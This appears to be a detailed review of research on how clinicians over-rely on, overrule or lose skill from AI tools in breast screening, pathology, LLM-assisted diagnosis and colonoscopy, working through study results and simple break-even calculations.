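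Alternatively, the false alarms may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had three AI marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did so with it. A score of 35 may have made them less worried about something they had already noticed. If so, deferring to the AI could have both raised specificity on these cases and lowered sensitivity on the missed cancers.

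Both results could also come from a general reluctance to recall women in the second round. Every reader worked without AI first, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order. The eye tracking is some evidence against this explanation. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, whereas a general change in behaviour should have affected the other cases too.

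The changes in gaze were small. On the missed cancers, fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) fell by about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. That seems too little to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it, although an average for the whole image could hide a larger change at the tumour.

Dratsch's less experienced radiologists often followed suggestions that were too high, while Taib's readers resisted false alarms. Experience may explain part of the difference, since Dratsch's most experienced group was the least affected by high suggestions. The type of output may also matter, because a BI-RADS category is a conclusion about the whole case, while a mark only shows the reader where to look. The two experiments do not conflict, but programme managers who had read only Dratsch's would worry about false alarms among their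 junior staff and might overlook missed cancers among their senior staff.

AI can also improve how radiologists search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* describes another eye-tracking experiment, with 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions. RSNA (2025) reports that the AI made them more accurate and helped them give more attention to suspicious areas. But drawing attention to one area can do harm when the tumour is somewhere else.

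A week after the full report of Taib's experiment, the same journal published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that both results are real, so the radiologist and the AI need to be tested together.

### When clinicians change a correct answer

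Another way to measure the bias is to record a clinician's own answer first and count how often the AI changes it for the worse. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

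Laboratories need samples with at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, so Rosbach and colleagues counted a pathologist's estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

The participants gave 560 estimates with AI. In 67 cases, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold from the side they had been on without it. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is within the 6% to 11% range in earlier medical studies.

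That 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant was already wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the pathologists followed the AI's wrong advice. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for 112 estimates, and the participants had originally been right on 90 of them. The 38 reversals would then be 42% of the cases in which the AI could have changed a right answer to a wrong one. The 112 and 90 are invented, but they show that a rate of 7% can be compatible with strong deference.

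The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. People rarely give the same estimate twice, so some estimates would have crossed the threshold on a second attempt even without advice. The experiment did not ask for a second estimate without advice, so it has no comparison.

The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, even though the harmful reversals outnumbered the helpful ones. The estimates' average distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

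Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, by working out how much weight the participants gave to the AI:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

The weight *w* ranges from 0, where the participant ignores the AI, to 1, where she adopts its answer completely. In the experiment it was about 0.44. At that weight, a pathologist who would have said 20% and sees an AI estimate of 40% would answer about 29%, which crosses the threshold. A clinician can therefore make a serious error even when she gives her own judgement slightly more weight than the AI's.

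*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI product for mammography on ten trainee radiologists with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience. The trainees rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw their earlier ratings alongside the AI's output and could revise them. They changed the BI-RADS category in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Their sensitivity to suspicious findings rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, measured against the consensus of two experts, not confirmed cancers.

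This result is much milder than Dratsch's, although these trainees were also inexperienced. Cîrlig and colleagues used the product's real output and did not select cases in which it was wrong. Seeing their own earlier ratings may also have encouraged the trainees to keep them. But counting changed answers can miss some over-reliance. If a trainee has overlooked a tumour and the AI also reports nothing, her rating stays the same, and nobody can tell whether she would have noticed the tumour on a second look without the AI.

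### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model's advice can include a fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of such advice with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were offered the model's original advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

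Doctors offered the original advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the altered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The altered advice was wrong in only three of the six cases, so if the errors did not affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the affected cases by an average of about 28 points. Doctors could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group did.

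Like Dratsch's experiment, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the difference is the benefit of right advice, which the group given wrong advice did not receive. Every doctor had been trained, so the trial cannot show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. Although newer models make fewer errors than ChatGPT-4o, the researchers wrote the errors in this trial themselves, so the result shows how doctors respond to errors, not how often a model makes them.

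*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that compared the decisions of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without any.

Doctors may also follow wrong advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. These experiments may therefore partly measure a general readiness to accept advice, which would also affect a radiologist who knows a colleague's opinion before reading an image.

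### How far the experiments apply to screening

In each of the main experiments with images, the AI or software was wrong much more often than a screening programme would accept.

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong outputs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 39 readers | 20 of 30 cancers | Other readers without prompts |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 cases | The same radiologists with right suggestions |
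| Taib and colleagues | 10 readers | 28 of 60 cases | The same readers without AI |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology staff | Large errors on about half the images | The same staff without AI |

Researchers use enriched test sets because AI errors are otherwise too rare to study. In a programme where 60 of every 10,000 women have cancer and the AI misses 12 of the 60, a study would need about 11,700 women to include 14 missed cancers, the number in Taib's set. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would need more than two years to see that many.

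Enriching a test set with AI errors can make automation bias look smaller or larger than it would be in practice. Readers who notice many errors in one session may stop trusting the AI, while a radiologist who has seen thousands of correct results has little reason to doubt the next one. But researchers may also select missed cancers that people can see, so readers have more detections to lose by deferring to the AI. Taib's readers, working without AI, found 71% of the cancers it missed. If radiologists in practice would find only 30% of the cancers their AI misses, deferring to it could lower their detection of those cancers by at most 30 percentage points.

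Without AI, Taib's readers cleared only 21% of the healthy women in the false-alarm group, whereas radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial cleared 98.5% of all healthy women. Taib's test images must have looked unusually suspicious, or the readers must have been unusually willing to recall, or both. An improvement from 21% to 39% under these conditions is no basis for predicting how the recall rate would change in a screening programme.

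Participants may have taken less care and accepted advice more readily than they would at work, because no patient depended on their answers. But they also knew they were in an experiment and could expect to see disease. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than at work, so laboratory experiments may underestimate omission errors.

Simulating the AI also makes results harder to apply to real products, because researchers can attach a wrong category to any image, whereas a real AI often fails on faint or unusual tumours that people also find hard. Dratsch's results show how radiologists respond to suggestions presented as an AI's, but not how they would respond to a particular product's mistakes. Taib and Rosbach avoided this problem by using real systems.

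The experiments were also small. Dratsch's very experienced group had five members, so each counted for a fifth of its average. Taib's readers all saw the same 14 missed cancers, so a few unusual images could have strongly influenced the result. According to Hall, Taib and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one company's software and their readers had little experience working with AI. Greater familiarity could make readers either more cautious or more trusting.

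There is some evidence from real patients, though not from screening. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots. That proportion cannot be applied to mammography, where the more serious danger is often that the AI misses a cancer.

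### How many cancers could over-reliance cost?

Take the 60 cancers among 10,000 women from the earlier example, and suppose that the AI misses 12 of them. The loss if readers respond as they did in Taib's experiment is:

12 × (0.71 − 0.39) = 3.84

The readers would miss about four cancers that they would have found without the AI. To make up for this, they would have to find about four more of the other 48, a rise in sensitivity of 8 percentage points on those cancers (3.84 ÷ 48). If they found 36 of the 48 without the AI, they would need to find 40 with it.

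In general, if the AI misses a share *m* of cancers and the readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by *d* points, the gain they need on the remaining cancers to break even is:

*d* × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

| Cancers the AI misses | Gain needed if sensitivity on them falls by 32 points | Gain needed if it falls by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 8.0 points | 2.5 points |
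| 30% | 13.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 40% | 21.3 points | 6.7 points |

Better software makes it easier for readers to break even, provided that they do not trust it much more. Suppose an update halves the AI's misses from 12 cancers to six, but the readers become so confident in it that they find none of the six. Their sensitivity on the cancers the AI misses would fall by 71 points instead of 32, and they would lose about 4.3 cancers, slightly more than with the older software. To break even, they would need to gain 7.9 points on the other 54, almost the same as before.

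The calculation applies to one reader. A second reader who does not see the AI's output would find some of the cancers that the first reader misses.

Even if the total number of cancers detected stayed the same, patients would be worse off if the four additional cancers found were overdiagnosed and the four missed were going to spread.

### What makes over-reliance more or less likely

More experienced clinicians are generally less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions. In the pathology experiment, predicted reliance was about 0.18 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, among participants with more than 15 years in the profession than among those with less than five. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that, among 20 trainees who assessed breast cases, the odds of bias at the higher training level were about one-eleventh of those at the lower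 level. However, the sample was small, and the trainees read descriptions of the findings instead of interpreting images.

Experience gives less protection when the AI misses something. Most of Taib's readers were experienced, and Povyakalo's most skilled readers had the largest drop in detecting difficult cancers, so a programme cannot assume that its best readers need the least protection. The drop may have been largest for them because they found more of these cancers unaided. A reader who finds 80% of the difficult cancers alone can miss many of them by deferring to the software, whereas one who finds only 20% would have missed most of them anyway.

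Difficult cases also make the AI's output harder to check, and Liu and colleagues report that people defer more when they cannot easily verify an answer. In the pathology experiment, participants recognised some of the AI's mistakes and gave its poor estimates less weight, but those estimates still influenced them. Someone reading a mammogram can notice a conspicuous tumour even if the AI does not mark it, but may have little reason to disagree with the AI if the tumour is faint.

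The evidence on workload is mixed. In the pathology experiment, harmful reversals occurred in 19 of 280 estimates with the ten-second countdown and 19 of 280 without it. With so few reversals, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in their frequency. But the answers in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Across all estimates, participants also gave the AI more weight when they had to hurry. Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not from a time limit on each one.

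The AI can also add to the workload. Taib's readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. Lowering the AI's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers may therefore slow readers down, because they will have more marks to check.

In the pathology experiment, people who were more confident in their unaided answers relied slightly less on the AI, though the association was barely statistically significant. People who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. The AI may have made them more confident and therefore less critical, or moving closer to its answer may have made them more confident. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the AI, and Cîrlig's trainees also gained confidence more often than they lost it. A clinician who accepts a wrong AI result may therefore be more confident in it than she would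 have been in her own correct answer.

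## How often do clinicians overrule the AI when it is right?

In the largest study of arbitration with AI, panels of British readers cleared 93 women with cancer whom the software had correctly flagged. In practice, this mistake would harm a patient in the same way as an omission error.

Counting how often readers overruled the AI when it was right measures algorithm aversion but does not explain it. The readers may have distrusted the AI, or they may have looked at the marked area and seen nothing, as they would have if a colleague had marked it.

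### How arbitration removed the AI's early findings

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Lucy Warren and colleagues compared two ways of reading old mammograms from two NHS centres in London. They started with 50,000 women and excluded about 9%, nearly all because the AI could not process their images, which left 45,602. The human arm used the decisions that two readers had made at the time, while the AI arm replaced the second reader with Google's software.

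Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. They looked at the mammogram and any earlier one before they saw the previous opinions. In the AI arm, these were the first reader's notes and the AI's marks, which appeared together without scores. Only one reader had used AI before, although all had practised on 100 example cases.

Follow-up of 39 months had identified 723 women with cancer. The counts below follow from the study's percentages.

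| Cancers | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled after arbitration | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at that screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
| Found at the next screen (235) | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
| Total (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

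Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm. After arbitration, its lead was nine, a difference that chance could explain. The gain in detection was about 3% with real arbitrators, whereas *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which did not include arbitration, had put it at 17.7% or more.

Nearly all of the AI's advantage had been in interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen. The panels recalled 31 of the 124 such cancers flagged in the AI arm (25%) and 21 of the 51 flagged in the human arm (41%). A person had already noticed something in all 51, so another person was more likely to notice it too. This could explain the gap, as could distrust of the AI.

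The AI arm still met the study's main goal of doing no worse than two human readers. It also needed 46% fewer ordinary readings, even counting the two human readings for each woman whose images the AI could not process. But it sent more cases to the panels. One centre arbitrates only when two readers disagree, and its arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. The other arbitrates every proposed recall, and its arbitrations rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125.

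Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Applying that factor to their published counts gives a smaller saving, about a third at each centre. The remaining work is also demanding, because about 93% of the women whose cases went to arbitration did not have cancer, and the panels had to identify those who did.

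### When overruling was reasonable

Of the 93 cancers that the AI flagged and the panels dismissed, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screen. The original readers had found the other 13. Experts not involved in the arbitration had recorded the exact site of the cancer for 84 of the women, so the researchers could check the AI's marks against it.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
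|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the last group, a panel that examined the mark and found healthy tissue was right about that tissue, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports a similar problem in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI gave a raised score to 10 of 18 mammograms that preceded an interval cancer, but in seven of those it marked a different part of the breast from the cancer.

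The panels could also see earlier mammograms, which Google's software did not use. These were available for three-quarters of the 93 women, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. In about two-thirds of the overruled cases with an earlier image, the panel reported that the image had changed their decision. A feature that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, so the lack of change is normally a good reason to clear a woman, but it can mislead when a cancer grows slowly.

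The AI wrongly flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and the panels cleared 2,307 of them. They also wrongly cleared 93 women with cancer, so they were right in 96% of the 2,400 cases in which they overruled the AI. If they had accepted all 2,400 flags, they would have recalled about 25 women without cancer for each additional woman with cancer, compared with four to one among the women the AI arm did recall. Further tests might also have missed some of the cancers for which the AI had marked the wrong place.

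In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the study, Xi and Golden (2026) describe the 93 cases as mistakes by the panels and call for research on building experts' trust and explaining the AI's results. More trust alone would be a poor remedy, because panels that accepted more flags, right or wrong, would also recall more healthy women. The panels need a way to tell the 93 cases from the 2,307.

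Of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five possible answers. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are often harmless.

### Does it matter that the opinion came from an AI?

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study of live screening, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women, and 5,489 examinations went to a consensus discussion. Flags from one radiologist led to recall more often than flags from the AI, but the recalls that began with the AI were more likely to find cancer, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

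Radiologists would produce this pattern if they demanded stronger evidence from an AI than from a colleague. They would recall few of the women it flagged, and many of those recalled would have cancer. The same might happen if they treated both alike but the AI's flags were a mixture of plain cancers and obvious false alarms. To tell whether the discussions were too strict, researchers would have to count the cancers that later appeared among the women they cleared.

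AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the trial's first results had raised concerns because radiologists seemed to agree with the AI too often when it was wrong and too rarely when it was right.

A French experiment could separate the effect of an opinion from the effect of its source, because the researchers randomised whether the opinion came from a radiologist or an AI and whether the second reader was told which. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI acted as first readers. Four other radiologists each read all 220 cases as second readers and made the final decision. They saw the first reader's marks and could keep them, dismiss them or add their own. Every mark was a plain box,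 so its appearance did not show whether it came from a radiologist or the AI.

The table covers both kinds of first reader and counts each breast separately.

| First reading | Second reader agreed | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 32 | 20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 201 | 193 |
| Correctly found nothing | 943 | 55 |
| Correctly found a cancer | 303 | 13 |

Of the 213 corrections, 193 removed a false alarm. After allowing for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI rather than a person (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). If second readers had corrected 40% of human errors, for example, twice the odds would mean correcting about 57% of the AI's, not 80%. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to second readers removing the AI's false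 alarms.

Despite this extra scrutiny, final decisions were correct for fewer breasts when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The researchers had set the AI's threshold so that it would find about as many cancers as the radiologists, and at that threshold it raised many more false alarms than they did. The second readers dismissed only some of these false alarms.

In half of the readings, the second readers knew whether the first reader was a person or the AI. They corrected the first reading in 19.1% of these, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. The paper's abstract attributes the difference to revealing that the first reader was an AI. However, the percentages represent 84 and 60 corrections in two groups of 440 readings, which together make up all 880 in the experiment, so they must also include human first readers. They are also shares of all readings,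 including those with no error to correct. Knowing the source seems to have made the second readers more critical, but these figures do not show how much of the effect was specific to AI.

Second readers dismissed 13 of the AI's correct findings, about one in 12, and none of a human first reader's. In six of the 13 cases they did not know the source, so prejudice against AI can be only part of the explanation unless they guessed. They could have guessed from a mark on an obviously harmless calcification, which a radiologist would seldom make.

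Most of the 13 were small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. False marks nearby may also have made clinicians trust the correct ones less. In one example from Sossavi and colleagues, the AI marked the cancer in the right breast but also marked healthy tissue in the left. There is a hint of the same effect in the British study, where women whose cancers the panels wrongly dismissed had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 among all the women with cancer.

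The French figures are more useful for comparing human and AI opinions than for estimating what happens in everyday practice. More than a third of the women had cancer, and the readers had no earlier mammograms. At a cancer prevalence of 0.6%, the readers would have recalled 17% of women after a human first reading and 21% after an AI one, several times the rate in the German or Swedish programme.

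### Can readers defer to an AI and distrust it at once?

Taib's readers overlooked more cancers when the AI had missed them, but they also rejected more of its false alarms. One hypothesis is that readers feel reassured when the AI marks nothing but scrutinise the marks it does make, because inspecting a marked spot is easier than searching the whole breast again. If so, the same reader could defer to the AI on one image and distrust it on the next.

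The French results fit the part of the hypothesis about marks. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications and 46% of those on tiny ones, but only 21% of those on benign masses. They were most critical where a harmless finding is easiest to recognise. The experiment included only 20 corrections of missed cancers, so it is a weak test of whether the absence of a mark reassures readers.

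The British study provides some indirect evidence. Its percentages imply that the panels considered about 36 cancers that the first human reader had flagged and the AI had not, and cleared about 24 of them. The panels may have decided that the first reader was wrong because the AI had not flagged these cancers. But the cancers were probably also harder to see, and the human arm missed almost as many of the cancers originally found at screening (26, against 27 in the AI arm).

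Other results fit less well, because clinicians often do accept AI output they can see. The British panels upheld 817 of the AI's false recalls, though the first reader may have flagged some of the same women. Dratsch's less experienced radiologists followed suggested categories that were too high, although a reader cannot check a category as directly as a mark. In the German programme, radiologists accepted almost half of the safety-net alerts they saw. It is not yet known whether rejecting the remaining 1,156 alerts spared women unnecessary tests or missed further cancers, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from follow-up data.

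A simpler explanation is that readers respond to how often each kind of output is right. Because disease is rare in screening, they would learn to accept "normal" results and doubt alarms, whether or not the AI marks the image.

If this explanation is right, readers should accept a larger share of alarms from an AI that raises fewer of them. The German software displayed its alert in 0.9% of examinations, and about a quarter of those alerts led to a recall. In the Scottish GEMINI study, the AI flagged about 12% of examinations after the human readers had decided against recall, and experts recalled only 4% of those women. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the two programmes used different software, and in GEMINI two people had already cleared each image, so the easier cancers had already been found. A fairer test would show the same marks to two similar groups of readers,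 with few false alarms for one group and many for the other.

### Cancers that no reader can see

If the AI flags an interval cancer that left no visible sign on the mammogram, even a careful and unbiased panel may clear the woman.

Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) examined how often clinicians overrule the AI when it is right in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*. Tomosynthesis builds a mammogram from thin slices, which makes overlapping tissue easier to separate. Three Norwegian radiologists who already knew where each cancer had appeared reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers.

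| Sign at the site of the cancer | Cancers | AI marked the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 8 | 5 |
| Subtle, might justify recall | 10 | 5 |
| Non-specific, would not justify recall | 9 | 5 |
| None that would justify recall | 19 | 1 |

The AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases (35%), but a reader could plausibly have acted on the mark in only 10 (22%). Even 22% may be too high, because the reviewers knew where to look and a screening panel does not. The proportion also varies with the software and the type of image. Moshina and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary mammograms in which, among the 120 interval cancers with the highest score, an older version of the same AI correctly marked 37 that reviewers had classed as true negatives.

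*Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025) found a similar tendency among 148 interval cancers at an American hospital. The AI flagged 90% of the mammograms on which a reader had plainly missed a cancer. It also marked the location of visible cancers more accurately (35% to 68%, depending on the type) than that of cancers that were not visible (0% to 50%). Much of the AI's benefit therefore comes from giving people a second chance to notice cancers they can see, and a panel should be able to confirm many of those findings.

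A Swiss study raises doubt about whether the AI detects cancers that people cannot see. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists reviewed mammograms from 119 women with interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones, without being told where any cancer had been. They would have sent 37 of the 119 women for further tests and saw no reason to test the other 82.

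The AI gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51.4% of the 37 and to 13.4% of the 82. Among women without breast cancer, 13.4% also had such a score. The value of a high score as evidence depends on the ratio between these rates:

share of cancers with a high score ÷ share of healthy women with a high score

For the visible cancers the ratio is 51.4 ÷ 13.4, or about 3.8, so a high score makes cancer considerably more likely. For the others it is 1, so the score does not change the odds. At this threshold, coincidence would account for all 11 of the others that the AI flagged, although Subelack and colleagues conclude that it can identify some cancers that radiologists cannot see. The researchers did not know whether the AI had marked the right place, and the sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to detect such cancers.

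The British figures suggest that when a panel rejects an AI flag, the woman still has more than twice the average risk of cancer, but much less than the risk that normally justifies a recall. Of the 2,400 cases in which the panels overruled the AI, 3.9% involved a woman diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The figure was 1.6% for all women in the study and 20% for those recalled in the AI arm.

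Re-examining an image the panel has already searched will not help much. A reviewer can instead add information the AI did not have, such as an earlier mammogram or the woman's symptoms, or order a different test. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* reports a proposal that readers consider supplemental screening when a woman's AI score is above a set threshold but her mammogram shows no visible sign of cancer. Subelack and colleagues list ultrasound, MRI and contrast-enhanced mammography as possible tests, and cite a trial in which choosing women for MRI by AI score found cancer more efficiently than choosing them by breast density.

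The number of extra tests could be large. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mirai shows promise for detecting interval breast cancers* describes a model that predicts a woman's risk from her mammogram. The researchers estimate that further tests for the 20% of women with the highest scores could find over 40% of interval cancers. In the standard arm of the MASAI trial, about 18 of every 10,000 women had an interval cancer. At that rate, testing the 2,000 of every 10,000 women with the highest scores would find about seven of these cancers, or about one for every 280 tests.

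## Does working with AI weaken clinicians' own skills?

Automation bias affects decisions that clinicians make while they have the AI's output. Deskilling is a decline in their unaided performance after they have worked with AI, so researchers can detect it only when the AI is off. A radiologist who misses a tumour because the software did not mark it may still read scans as well as before without the software the next day. A deskilled radiologist working without the software would miss more tumours than she did before she started using it.

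Trainees face a different risk. If they have always worked with AI, they may never acquire the skill. A before-and-after comparison cannot detect this, because they have no earlier performance without AI to compare.

Over-reliance on AI could deskill clinicians if routinely accepting its output gives them less practice at judging for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a paper on lung procedures, lists automation bias among the mechanisms of deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy.

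### What AI does during a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, mainly while withdrawing it. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the endoscopist can usually remove them during the procedure. Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Unlike a clinician reading a mammogram, the endoscopist also controls which images are captured, so the software cannot mark a polyp behind a fold that the endoscopist never inspects.

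The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It depends on the patients as well as the endoscopist, because adenomas are more common in men and older people. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) cites observational research in which each extra percentage point in the rate was associated with about 3% fewer interval cancers.

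Randomised trials mostly show that endoscopists find adenomas in a larger share of examinations while the AI is on. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which this rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. In two trials that Sánchez reviews, it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. But endoscopists who already find many adenomas may gain little. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* summarises a trial with 1,373 participants in which the rates were 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without.

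Many of the extra adenomas are tiny. In the trials that measured advanced growths, which are more likely to become cancer, endoscopists found them in 12.7% of examinations with AI and 11.5% without. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, AI also leads endoscopists to remove roughly 11–39% more harmless polyps, and no randomised trial has yet shown that it reduces cancers or deaths. The American Gastroenterological Association considered the evidence on long-term outcomes so uncertain that in 2025 it made no recommendation on using the software.

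### The Polish study

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the software's introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

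| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

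If the relationship between detection and interval cancers held here, a six-point fall in detection would mean about a fifth more interval cancers. But the endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. They found six cancers in the earlier period and eight in the later one, though these numbers are too small to be informative.

### Could something else explain the fall?

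This was an observational study, and AI was not the only thing that changed. The patients on AI-free days were slightly younger than those examined earlier (median age 59 against 62), which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men (45.4% against 38.0%), which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. Other differences could still matter, because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

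Workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, even with the first 100 at each centre excluded. Endoscopists with more patients may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal times. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

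A heavier workload or a change in patients should also have lowered detection on the days when the AI was on. Detection on those days was lower than before the AI was introduced, but the difference was not statistically significant. Deskilling could produce the same pattern if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, so this comparison does not show whether deskilling was the cause.

Selection of patients for AI is a less likely explanation, because the date determined whether the system was on. But Zhou points out that the paper doesn't make clear whether every patient in the later AI-free group was randomly assigned to it. The endoscopists also knew when the AI was off, which could have affected how they worked.

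Chance variation between endoscopists and centres may have contributed too. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female endoscopists but by only 2.9 among the 14 men. The women performed about a quarter of the examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Because the groups were so small, the difference may reflect the particular individuals or where they worked.

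Budzyń and colleagues kept the two periods short to limit the influence of time trends. They argue that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But it is also unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in that time. A change in attention or effort is more plausible, and the researchers suggest that clinicians used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when they used AI, and a mammography experiment in which detection fell when readers expected AI support. If attention is the cause, the effect might be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill.

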